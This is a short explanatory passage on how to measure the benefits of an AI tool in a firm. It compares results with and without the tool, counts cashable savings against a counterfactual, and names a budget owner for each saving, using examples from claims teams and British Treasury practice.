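Sassone noted in 1988 that economists had agreed by the late 1970s that an analyst should compare results with and without a system, rather than before and after it. Suppose a claims team settles 1,000 claims a month before it gets an AI tool and 1,080 afterwards. Over the same months, a similar team without the tool goes from 1,000 to 1,050. The tool added about 30 claims a month, since the first team would have settled the other 50 without it.

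The same rule applies to cashable savings. If the firm had already frozen hiring, the three vacancies would have stayed empty without AI. British departments likewise can't claim an efficiency saving when they spend less because demand was lower than forecast.

#### Naming who will bank the saving

Each cashable saving should have an owner, normally the manager whose budget will shrink. The Treasury has departments rate the progress of these savings from 0 (a basic idea) to 5 (actual spending reflects the saving). A firm that has rolled out its licences and trained its staff, but hasn't yet cut any budget, would be at level 4 at most.

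Sallam and Elliot advise companies to have finance approve the calculation and to set a deadline for the benefits, such as 12 months. In the example above, the head of the department that lost three people would agree to a $336,000 budget cut from a fixed date. If no manager agrees to a cut, the firm should report the time as freed, even if the pilot showed a large time saving.
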